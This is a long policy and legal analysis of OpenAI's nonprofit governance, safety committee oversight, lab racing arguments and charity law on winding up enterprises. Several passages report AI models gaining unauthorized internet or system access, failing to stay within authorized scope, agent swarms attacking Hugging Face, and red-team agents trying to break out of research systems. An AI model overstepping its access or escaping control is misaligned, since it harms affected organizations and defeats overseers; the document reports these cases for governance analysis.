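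The coalition rates OpenAI's compliance with the safety-only rule as "potentially noncompliant", partly because of this incident, but the facts it gives do not support that rating. To break the rule, Group's directors would have to weigh something other than the mission, and the coalition has no evidence that they discussed these tests at all. Responders and engineers seem to have made the decisions, and the rule would apply to employees only if the board made it company policy. An AI lab's staff make many safety decisions that never reach its board, and a rule about directors' reasons does not cover them.

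The incident is stronger evidence of a gap in oversight. The memorandum did not require the responders who saw the warning signs in June to report them to the SSC, and the public does not know whether anyone did. The models were in internal testing, so no release decision would have brought them before the committee. The SSC's authority covers model development as well as release, so it could have demanded better safeguards if it had known. After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation.

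### The pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI held back some of its own work in the following months. In August it concluded that Astra might have a "critical" level of cyber capability, the most serious category in its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August it announced that a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI some credit for the pause. But it objected that OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, and had not done so when it gave Astra that label in September.

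A second pause began in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, which OpenAI announced on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI let teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, then fixed the weaknesses they found. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

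Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is the closest real case to the opening example, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own test results. If the SSC demanded that OpenAI shelve the release, the case would be strong evidence that the Foundation's oversight works, but it is unclear whether the committee had any part in the decision.

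The accounts of the August and September pauses name only the company as the decision-maker. They give security reasons, and none attributes a pause to the safety-only rule or to a legal duty. The directors may have had the rule in mind, but a company with no mission might well have done the same, because a lab whose models attack other businesses can expect lawsuits and lost customers. The pauses suggest that OpenAI can tolerate short delays, but they reveal much less about whether its directors would accept a long one that helped a rival.

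The agreements had a clearer effect on the Foundation's board. They set a deadline for adding a second director who was not on Group's board, and Christiano's appointment met it about six weeks early. OpenAI Report Card dismisses this as the "bare minimum" and suggests it was a public relations move. But Not for Private Gain called in 2025 for a new director with expertise relevant to safety oversight, and Christiano's background in AI safety fits that request well.

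### The critics' reviews and OpenAI's replies

Just before Christiano's appointment, the September review went through the agreements clause by clause. The table compares the review's findings on the main conditions with later events.

| Condition | Not For Private Gain's finding, September 2026 | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-only rule | In Group's certificate, but "potentially noncompliant" in practice | OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards |
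| SSC's approval right | Presumed compliant, though the contract is secret | No known change |
| SSC's power to halt releases | Compliant, based on Kolter's testimony | No known change |
| Staff and resources for the Foundation | "Potentially noncompliant", with no known oversight staff | No known change |
| Second nonprofit-only director | Not yet appointed | Christiano joined on 9 September |
| Annual public report | Not yet published | Unclear |

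OpenAI Report Card, published in October, is harsher. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", which is fair given that nine of the board's 11 directors still have two roles. Its criticism on safety is less precise. It reports that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years, including the Preparedness team just before the Hugging Face incident, and connects this to the Foundation's supposed duty to staff the SSC. But those teams worked for the company, and closing them would not by itself break any clause of the memorandum, although it would give the SSC a good reason to ask who now does their work.

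Critics have also accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, which is separate from the restructuring agreements. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model. The law sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation for developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. It may be easier to enforce than the safety-only rule because a missing document is much easier to prove than a director's improper motive.

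OpenAI does not appear to have answered either review directly. Its closest reply came in November, when California sued it under unfair-competition and nuisance law over the Hugging Face incident. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes spokesperson Drew Pusateri complaining that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

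Pusateri has a point about the other labs. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, although it considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. But the comparison does not answer the complaint about the restructuring agreements, because only OpenAI made those promises.

On the day California sued, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its safety work from within. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the organizations can get access to source code, monitoring systems and some unreleased models, depending on the assessment. Their work could partly make up for the SSC's apparent lack of staff if the committee sees the results.

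Some safety researchers were disappointed because Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes one researcher who said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

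OpenAI presented the program as a way to support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. OpenAI could therefore narrow or end the assessments without necessarily breaking its agreements with the attorneys general. The SSC could probably prevent that by using its power under the memorandum to require outside assessment as a safeguard before a model's release.

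## The argument that staying at the frontier serves the mission

When OpenAI Group's directors make a safety decision, they cannot count investors' financial interests in favor of a launch. They may count the company's competitive position if they honestly believe it helps AGI benefit everyone. The frontier argument, that a lab has to build and sell leading models to influence how safely AI develops, gives them a reason to believe this. A board that accepts the argument can treat revenue, market share and speed as ways of serving the mission, so it might approve nearly every launch that a profit-seeking board would.

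### The case the labs make

In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI based the argument on the cost of computing power. It said GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. OpenAI said it added a for-profit arm in 2019 because of these costs and because companies with no charitable purpose were spending billions on the same work.

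OpenAI explained the restructuring it announced in December 2024 in much the same way. Many potential investors had turned down its recent funding rounds because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and those who did invest made their money conditional on OpenAI changing its structure. Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion.

These figures show how much it costs to stay among the leaders, but not that humanity would be worse off if OpenAI fell behind. The letter's main support for that claim is a warning that AGI could end up with a few people and companies "not expressly focused on the broader public interest".

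Anthropic has been more direct about why its own presence should help. Lawfare reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI because he feared it did not take AI's dangers seriously enough. It also quotes the company as calling its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

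A careful lab can use its position at the frontier for research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that pausing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares safety research on them to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. Outsiders can study a released model to some extent, but usually only the lab that built it can examine how training shaped it.

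A leading lab can also influence its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also hopes to influence the law, and the essay outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and limits on how fast companies can use AI to build better AI.

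Events in September 2026 partly support him. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators with employee-like access, and Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. But the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic's example changed what its main rival promised, but it has had less effect on what either company does.

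The labs see benefits in releasing models as well as in building them. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing a series of gradually stronger models so that people and governments could adapt, and to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Delay can also harm patients. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Under a mission to benefit all of humanity, directors can take such losses seriously, although a three-month delay would do far less harm than giving up the technology.

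AI lab leaders also make a national version of the argument to governments. In *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, Ma (2024) reports on a newspaper article in which Altman presented a choice between "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI". Amodei likewise insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This version supports an American lead over China, but OpenAI's directors can't use it to decide whether they need to launch before Anthropic.

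### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Semafor reports that Anthropic, under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, promised to stop training any model that crossed a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model was safe. That promise limited how far the frontier argument could justify further training. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still publishes recommendations for the whole industry, but it will not commit to following them alone. Some of its commitments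 apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", and the same words appear in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. So Anthropic gave up a definite promise because of a forecast about its rivals. The forecast may be right, but the reasoning applies only if the rivals are careless. If OpenAI and Google had comparable safeguards, a pause by Anthropic would not leave the field to "developers with the weakest protections".

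Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because one of the commitments Anthropic abandoned was a promise not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Such a commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep, and competition is the most predictable reason it would become so.

Anthropic had another reason, unrelated to rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or to pause. The same problem could affect any strict duty of restraint. If a finding by OpenAI's staff automatically stopped a launch, managers would have a strong reason to keep staff from writing one.

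### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows how much one has to assume for the frontier argument to hold. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of any real lab's chances.

Suppose a lab has probability *s* of building AGI first. A good outcome has probability *p1* if the lab is first and *p2* if another lab is. By racing, the lab also puts pressure on everyone else to hurry, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by *r*, whoever wins. If the lab leaves, the chance of a good outcome is just *p2*. If it stays, the chance is:

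*s* × *p1* + (1 − *s*) × *p2* − *r*

Staying is therefore better only if *r* is less than *s*(*p1* − *p2*).

Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of winning the race, and a good outcome is 90% likely if it wins and 80% likely if another lab does. Staying at the frontier then gives an 83% chance of a good outcome, before subtracting the harm from racing, and leaving gives 80%. The lab should stay only if its racing lowers the chance of a good outcome by less than three percentage points. That is a small margin for a lab that considers itself much safer than its rivals. If its safety advantage were two points instead of ten, the limit would fall to 0.6 points.

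The limit also depends on how the lab affects its rivals. Amodei mostly claims that Anthropic's presence makes other companies safer, and he says his strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Safer rivals would raise *p2*. If the lab's presence raised it from 80% to 82%, staying would gain another 1.4 points and the limit would be 4.4 points. But a lab that left could also help its rivals. If it lent its staff to a careful competitor, as in OpenAI's promise to stop and assist, and this raised the chance of a good outcome to 82%, the limit would be only one point, assuming the lab's presence had no benefit for its rivals.

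So far the example compares only racing and leaving, but the board can also stay at the frontier and release its models more slowly. In the release decision that opened this reference, the safety staff want three more months of testing, and nobody asks OpenAI to leave. In the table, the chance of a good outcome if another lab is first is still 80%, and racing at full speed does two points of harm.

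| Option | Chance of being first | Good outcome if first | Harm from racing | Overall chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0% | Not applicable | 0 points | 80% |
| Stay at full speed | 30% | 90% | 2 points | 81% |
| Stay, but release more slowly | 25% | 90% | 1 point | 81.5% |
| Release more slowly and use the time for testing | 25% | 92% | 1 point | 82% |

The overall chance of a good outcome is higher when the lab slows down, even though the lab is less likely to win. A five-point drop in its chance of being first lowers the overall chance by only half a point, because a good outcome is only ten points more likely when this lab wins. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the harm from racing by more than half a point or makes the lab's own model sufficiently safer; otherwise, full speed is better.

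The frontier argument may be a good reason to remain a leading lab, but it is a much weaker defense of a particular launch date. A board needs a further reason to believe that a three-month delay would make the lab lose that position. A long delay might do so, particularly if revenue from the launch pays for the computers that will train the next model. The directors would have to look at the company's cash, its contracts and how quickly customers switch to rivals.

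Evidence from the labs suggests they can survive some delay. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", but it did not claim to have lost its place among the leading labs. Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points". Yet *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, by the technology critic Karpf (September 2026), described Anthropic as currently winning the race. The companies' accounts deserve some suspicion because each is judging its own sacrifices, but the evidence is still hard to reconcile with the idea that any delay is fatal.

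### What race models add

The harm from racing in the example is a single number. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of what makes that harm larger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, but precautions slow it down. The team with the highest skill minus precautions wins, and its precautions determine the chance that its AI is safe.

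A team gets 1 for winning safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is how much it dislikes losing to that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's skill, the leader can take precautions equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them. If it leads by 0.2 and enmity is 1, it takes precautions of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Taking more precautions would tempt the follower to cut its own and overtake. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its precautions to 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60%.

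The model gives some support to the argument when a careful lab has a wide lead, because the lead lets it be cautious. The argument is weaker for a lab in close second place, because its presence pushes the leader to cut precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic may be in roughly this position with each other. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the two companies dominate progress and that others will struggle to catch up.

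Armstrong and his colleagues also found that more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger. The frontier argument may add to that enmity. If a lab tells its staff and investors that AGI in a rival's hands would be a disaster for the public, they have a reason to accept more risk to avoid losing.

More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, so this result does not clearly count against OpenAI's decision to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. OpenAI published its figures to help create shared standards, and labs could hardly agree on limits without a common measure.

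The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a newer two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its four inputs are the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these, both players may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but distrust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

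Anthropic's 2026 policy assumes something like the last case. According to the newspaper, the laggard in the model stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If this is right, a lab worried about careless rivals might achieve more by sharing evidence of danger with them than by staying ahead. But both models are theoretical, so directors can use them to see which facts matter but not to determine how much harm OpenAI's racing does.

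### Objections and replies

The frontier argument can seem to excuse anything, because directors who want to rush a launch or sign a risky contract can always say that the money and influence will help them make AI safer later. The break-even example partly answers this objection, because it shows that the argument fails when a lab is not much safer than its rivals or when its racing does too much harm. Directors could write down their estimates before a launch and find that they do not justify launching. OpenAI's letter to the attorney general contains no such estimate.

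Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or why Anthropic would recognize in time that the belief was wrong. Anthropic does promise to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Over time, these reports could show whether the evidence ever changes the company's decisions, and a promise to stop is very difficult to test without some record of this kind.

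Another problem is that every lab can make the same argument. OpenAI warned California about xAI, Meta and Google, while Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough. Suppose three labs each believe that their presence raises the chance of a good outcome by three percentage points and that their racing lowers it by two. All three will stay. If none is safer than the others, their presence adds nothing, and together they lower the chance by six points.

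A lab could reply that some lab has to be the most careful, and it might be right to think it is the one. But disagreement among rivals gives each of them a reason to lower its estimate of its own advantage. Recent events do too. Amodei acknowledges that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The case for being first also weakens as the Race to the Top succeeds. If Anthropic persuades OpenAI to adopt its best practices, it matters less which of them builds AGI first. Amodei also concedes that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Both points support staying close to the frontier without trying to extend a lead.

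Thezvi has a deeper objection, which is that even the most careful lab's standards may be far too low. The break-even example doesn't reveal this because it depends only on the difference between labs. If the chance of a good outcome were 30% with the careful lab and 20% with its rivals, the limit on harm would still be three points. Staying might then be slightly better than leaving, but both would be terrible options, and the important question would be how to slow everyone down.

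The directors may also have selfish reasons to believe the argument. The OpenAI Foundation holds nearly all its wealth in the business, and several of its directors have interests connected to OpenAI. Karpf raises the same concern about Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

A financial motive does not make a belief false or insincere. In their 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers called it "outrageous" to suggest that employees had supported Altman in 2023 only for money. Self-interest could also explain calls to slow down, since a limit on progress might protect the companies already in the lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The best response is probably for people with no stake in the company to check the board's estimates. How much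 a court would defer to a convenient but honest belief is a separate question, discussed later.

### The labs' own calls for limits

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The total soon passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

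Amodei went further in September, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He argued that spending an extra year or two on safety work before models become critically capable could "greatly reduce the risk". He did not propose to halt training, and in November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

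Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a main topic of recent discussions at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In their essay of 30 November, he and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They also wanted labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would prefer not to build superintelligence at all if it meant that people lost control of their future.

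OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading labs might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. No such agreement was reached, and OpenAI kept racing for the next three years. It could answer that slowing down without the other labs would have achieved little.

This answer is consistent with the labs' recent statements. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that the industry may soon need to slow down but that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. Directors can sincerely believe that everyone should slow down and that their own company should not go first. But Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's government dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook". If directors will accept restraint only after governments coordinate it,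 and governments refuse, directors can use the frontier argument to justify racing indefinitely.

### What the directors appear to believe

The November essay is good evidence of what Altman believes, and he is a director as well as the chief executive. It is weaker evidence of what the other directors believe, since they may not have approved or even read it before publication. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called the limit on superintelligence a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

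The essay would still make it hard for him to claim that he saw no danger in rapid progress, or that faster is always better for humanity. But a general wish for the industry to slow down does not show that he, or any other director, thought a particular launch was worse for the mission than a delay.

The statement about never building superintelligence comes closest to a limit on the frontier argument, and it contains no exception for a rival that is about to build superintelligence first. Suppose the safety staff told the board that a new model would probably escape human control and that no available safeguard would prevent it. A director who voted to launch because a competitor would soon do the same would contradict OpenAI's published position. The directors could reply that the model was not yet superintelligent, or that a careless rival's version would be even more dangerous. The essay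 does not address the second reply, which the frontier argument relies on most.

Most release decisions will involve a smaller and less certain danger. The board's own papers would be the most useful evidence in those cases. If the directors compared a launch in six weeks with one in three months, and estimated how each would affect safety, revenue and the company's position, they could honestly prefer either. If the only alternative to launching they considered was abandoning the frontier, they left out the slower course that Altman and Amodei now recommend for the whole industry.

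## Whether closing or shrinking a charity's enterprise can fulfil its purpose

Helen Toner was one of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. In the crisis that followed, she told colleagues that the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. A board that held this view could justify closing the company as well as delaying a launch.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, described the exchange under oath two years later. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever recalled that she said so even more directly than he had summarized. Futurism, relaying the New York Times's sources, reported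 more strongly that she thought the mission favored the company's destruction over Altman's return.

In *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), Toner says an OpenAI lawyer warned her that the company might collapse and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. She considered this intimidation and maintained that even a collapse might "align with the mission". According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, she reasoned that the nonprofit's mission did not by definition need the for-profit arm. She also denied that the board had wanted to slow OpenAI down, so she seems to have seen collapse as an acceptable risk rather than a goal.

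The lawyer's warning, as Toner relates it, overstates the directors' duties. They owe those duties to the nonprofit's purpose, so they do not breach them merely because its business fails. But the business was OpenAI's main means of influencing AI, and directors who let it collapse would need a good reason to think the mission was better off without it. That was hard to argue in November 2023, because most of the staff were soon threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, where they could have carried on much the same work without a charitable mission. Toner and Sutskever agreed that destroying OpenAI could in principle serve its mission, but disagreed about whether it would have done so then. Sutskever testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which it would, but he definitely did not think so at the time.

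### Activities and outcomes

Under charity law, whether closing or shrinking an enterprise can fulfil a charity's purpose depends on how its founders wrote that purpose. Suppose two charities each run a lifeboat. One exists to operate a lifeboat station in its harbor, and the other to prevent drowning along the coast. The next town then buys a faster boat that reaches every wreck first. The charity for preventing drowning can close its station and give its crew and money to the neighbor. The charity for operating a station would have to change its purpose first, even if closing the station saved lives, because it would be giving up what it exists to do.

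OpenAI's certificate names an outcome, so on its plain wording OpenAI is much more like the charity for preventing drowning. But a court might also look at what a charity has done for years and what it has told the public. Chan Loui argues that the OpenAI nonprofit's "primary activity" is overseeing the company's development of AGI. She accepts that a charity with a general purpose could plausibly replace one activity with another, but thinks OpenAI's purpose is tied much more closely to its control of the business. She was arguing against the 2024 plan to give up that control, but someone who wanted to keep OpenAI at the frontier could use her argument to claim that a nonprofit with no AI business to oversee has abandoned its purpose.

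### Three hospitals and a college

The leading cases mostly concern hospitals. Queen of Angels was a Los Angeles charity formed in 1927. Quimbee's *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* gives its primary purpose as operating a hospital, although its articles also allowed other medical charity. When the hospital ran into financial trouble, the charity arranged to lease it to an outside operator for millions of dollars and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. California's attorney general objected to this use of the money, and in 1977 the state's Court of Appeal agreed. The articles permitted clinics, but the charity had presented itself to the public as a hospital and could not stop running one to run clinics instead.

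Hahnemann Hospital, a charity dating from 1892, existed to run a homeopathic hospital in Massachusetts. It built one in 1939 and 1940 with money from a trust that Mary Ida Converse had set up. In 1984 its board agreed to sell the hospital to a for-profit company and become a grantmaker. The following year the board widened the charity's purposes to cover any activity that promotes public health.

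In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital*, Justice Abrams (1986) called a charity's sale of its hospital an "abandonment" of its principal activity, but she did not think this alone made the sale unlawful. State law let a charity sell all its assets. The main constraint was the Converse trust, which let the board support other institutions only after deciding that running its own hospital was "unwise or impracticable". Nothing in the record showed that the board had decided this. Abrams wrote that the sale would have left the charity "an empty shell" if it had not already amended its purposes, but because it had, it did not have to dissolve.

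The court was stricter about money. In a passage quoted in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Guidelines on Notice Requirements of G.L. c. 180, §8A(c)*, it worried that a charity could "evade dissolution by reconstituting itself" and then spend everything on its new purposes. So a Massachusetts board could rewrite its charity's purposes fairly freely, but it could not redirect existing funds to them whenever it liked. The decision relies heavily on one state's statutes and one donor's trust, so it offers limited guidance on Delaware law.

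In 1999, the board of Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital asked a New York trial court to approve the sale of the hospital's buildings to a cancer hospital and a property developer. The board planned to close the hospital and open outpatient clinics in poorer neighborhoods. The charity's main purposes, as listed in Quimbee's *Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*, were to run a hospital and a postgraduate medical school. New York law required the board to show that the price was fair and reasonable and that the sale would promote the charity's purposes. The judge found that it had shown neither. According to the summary of the ruling in LexPlug's *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*, a board may sell its assets to fund a new mission only as "a carefully chosen last resort", and not because its land has become valuable.

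In March 2015, the directors of Sweet Briar College, a women's college in Virginia, announced that it would close that summer for lack of money. The county attorney sued, arguing that the directors held the college in trust under the will that founded it. The trial judge doubted that trust law could apply to a corporation. Virginia's Supreme Court held in June that it could, and sent the case back without deciding whether the closure was lawful. The state's attorney general then brokered a settlement in which alumnae promised $12 million, he agreed to free $16 million of the endowment from donors' restrictions, and the college stayed open under a mostly new board. Because the case ended without a final ruling, it is weak authority on when a charity may close, but it shows how quickly a closure can be reversed when supporters think the board gave up too early.

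### How each side could use the cases

A lawyer defending OpenAI's place at the frontier could rely on *Queen of Angels*. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation stopped its frontier work and spent its money on safety policy and education. Its certificate permits both activities, much as the hospital's articles allowed clinics. But the lawyer could argue that a permitted sideline cannot replace the main work, which since 2015 has been building AI. The Foundation would also be changing from an operator into a grantmaker, as Hahnemann tried to do.

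The argument works only if building AI is OpenAI's purpose. The three hospitals' founding documents named running a hospital as a purpose, but OpenAI's certificate does not name building AI as one. If the stated purpose in *Queen of Angels* had been "to ensure that the sick of Los Angeles receive care", the court might well have allowed the clinics. OpenAI's history of building models would still matter, particularly if donors gave money because of it, but it probably wouldn't outweigh the certificate's text.

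Critics of commercialization can use the same cases, and their argument is stronger. If a hospital may not give up its purpose even for another good cause, a charity can hardly give it up for investors' returns. *Manhattan Eye* also supports them, because the judge objected to a board that let the value of an asset determine the mission. OpenAI's most valuable asset is its stake in a company whose price depends on growth. A board that kept racing mainly to protect that price would be making a similar mistake to the hospital board's, even though it would be keeping its enterprise open. This argument doesn't depend on the difference between activities and outcomes, since private profit is neither a charitable activity nor a charitable outcome.

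The critics have difficulty getting a court to hear their argument. The hospital cases reached court because the hospitals needed approval for a sale or because an attorney general objected to a large transaction. A lab that gradually puts revenue first may never sign anything that needs approval. The law on abandoning a purpose is therefore easier to apply to a board that shuts down its enterprise than to one that keeps it running for the wrong reasons.

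The boards in these cases were short of money or saw a better use for a building, and none claimed that its enterprise was doing harm. The cases leave open what directors should do when the enterprise itself threatens the purpose, as a hospital would if it infected more patients than it cured. If the charity's purpose is to keep people healthy, the directors could close the hospital themselves, and might have to, but they might need a court's permission to close it for good if the purpose is to run a hospital.

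### What lawful winding up requires

Massachusetts has unusually detailed rules for charities that dispose of substantially all their property and materially change what they do. A law passed after the Hahnemann decision requires approval by two-thirds of the voting members, or of the directors if there are no voting members, and at least 30 days' written notice to the attorney general. Under guidance from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, a charity should give notice whenever it disposes of more than 75% of its assets. The notice should explain how the board reached its decision, whether the price is fair, whether the buyer has ties to the charity and what will happen to the proceeds.

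Under the guidance, for example, a housing charity makes a material change if it sells its apartment building and uses the money to make grants. A school that moves its classes to another site for much the same community has not changed its activity. A charity that wants to spend the proceeds on materially different work must also persuade a court that its current work has become impossible, impracticable or illegal. A charity can dissolve only if a majority of its directors vote for it. The attorney general reviews the draft petition, and the state's highest court then decides which charities with similar missions receive the remaining assets.

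Massachusetts law does not govern OpenAI. Delaware's statute is looser and generally lets a majority of the board dissolve a nonprofit corporation that has no voting members. California requires charities incorporated there to give the attorney general 20 days' notice before selling substantially all their assets outside the usual course of their activities. Under federal tax law, a charity's remaining assets must go to other charitable or public uses when it dissolves, so the directors could not divide the money among themselves or pass it to investors. The restructuring agreements also require 21 days' notice before a change to OpenAI Group's control or mission.

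### Stopping, merging or dissolving

These rules apply to OpenAI in an unusual way because Group owns the laboratory, while the Foundation holds only a minority of Group's stock but can choose its directors.

OpenAI could stop training frontier models and continue with research, which is legally the easiest way to leave the race. Group's directors could decide this without a stockholder vote because the company would keep its assets and continue to exist. The safety-only rule would bar them from weighing investors' losses if they stopped because of a specific danger, but they would have to balance those losses against the mission if they stopped for another reason. The Foundation would still be conducting or funding AI research, as its certificate describes.

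Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gives this option some support. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, accepted under cross-examination that commercial products needed large amounts of computing power, but called it "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Campbell testified for Musk and was giving her opinion, not interpreting the certificate. The directors would also have to weigh the influence OpenAI might lose if it stopped developing frontier models.

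**A merger** would be harder to defend. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safer project and assist it, and in November 2023 its board briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders the weekend after Altman's dismissal, and that under the proposal Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter, though Toner publicly disputed his account, according to Marketing AI Institute. He said the talks ended soon afterwards because of practical obstacles, which he could not identify. He also said the board had rushed the process leading to Altman's removal because it was inexperienced. A merger agreed that same weekend would have been very hard to defend as an informed decision.

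Today, a merger would ordinarily need the approval of Group's directors and of stockholders with a majority of the votes, so Microsoft, employees and other investors would have a say they lacked in 2023. The Foundation would also have to justify what it received. Massachusetts may require court approval when a charity transfers a large part of its assets to another charity for much less than they are worth, and a cheap transfer to a for-profit company such as Anthropic would be harder to defend. If the Foundation exchanged control of Group for a minority stake in a combined company, it would keep a financial interest but lose its power to halt a release, though it could ask for a similar power in the new company as part of the deal.

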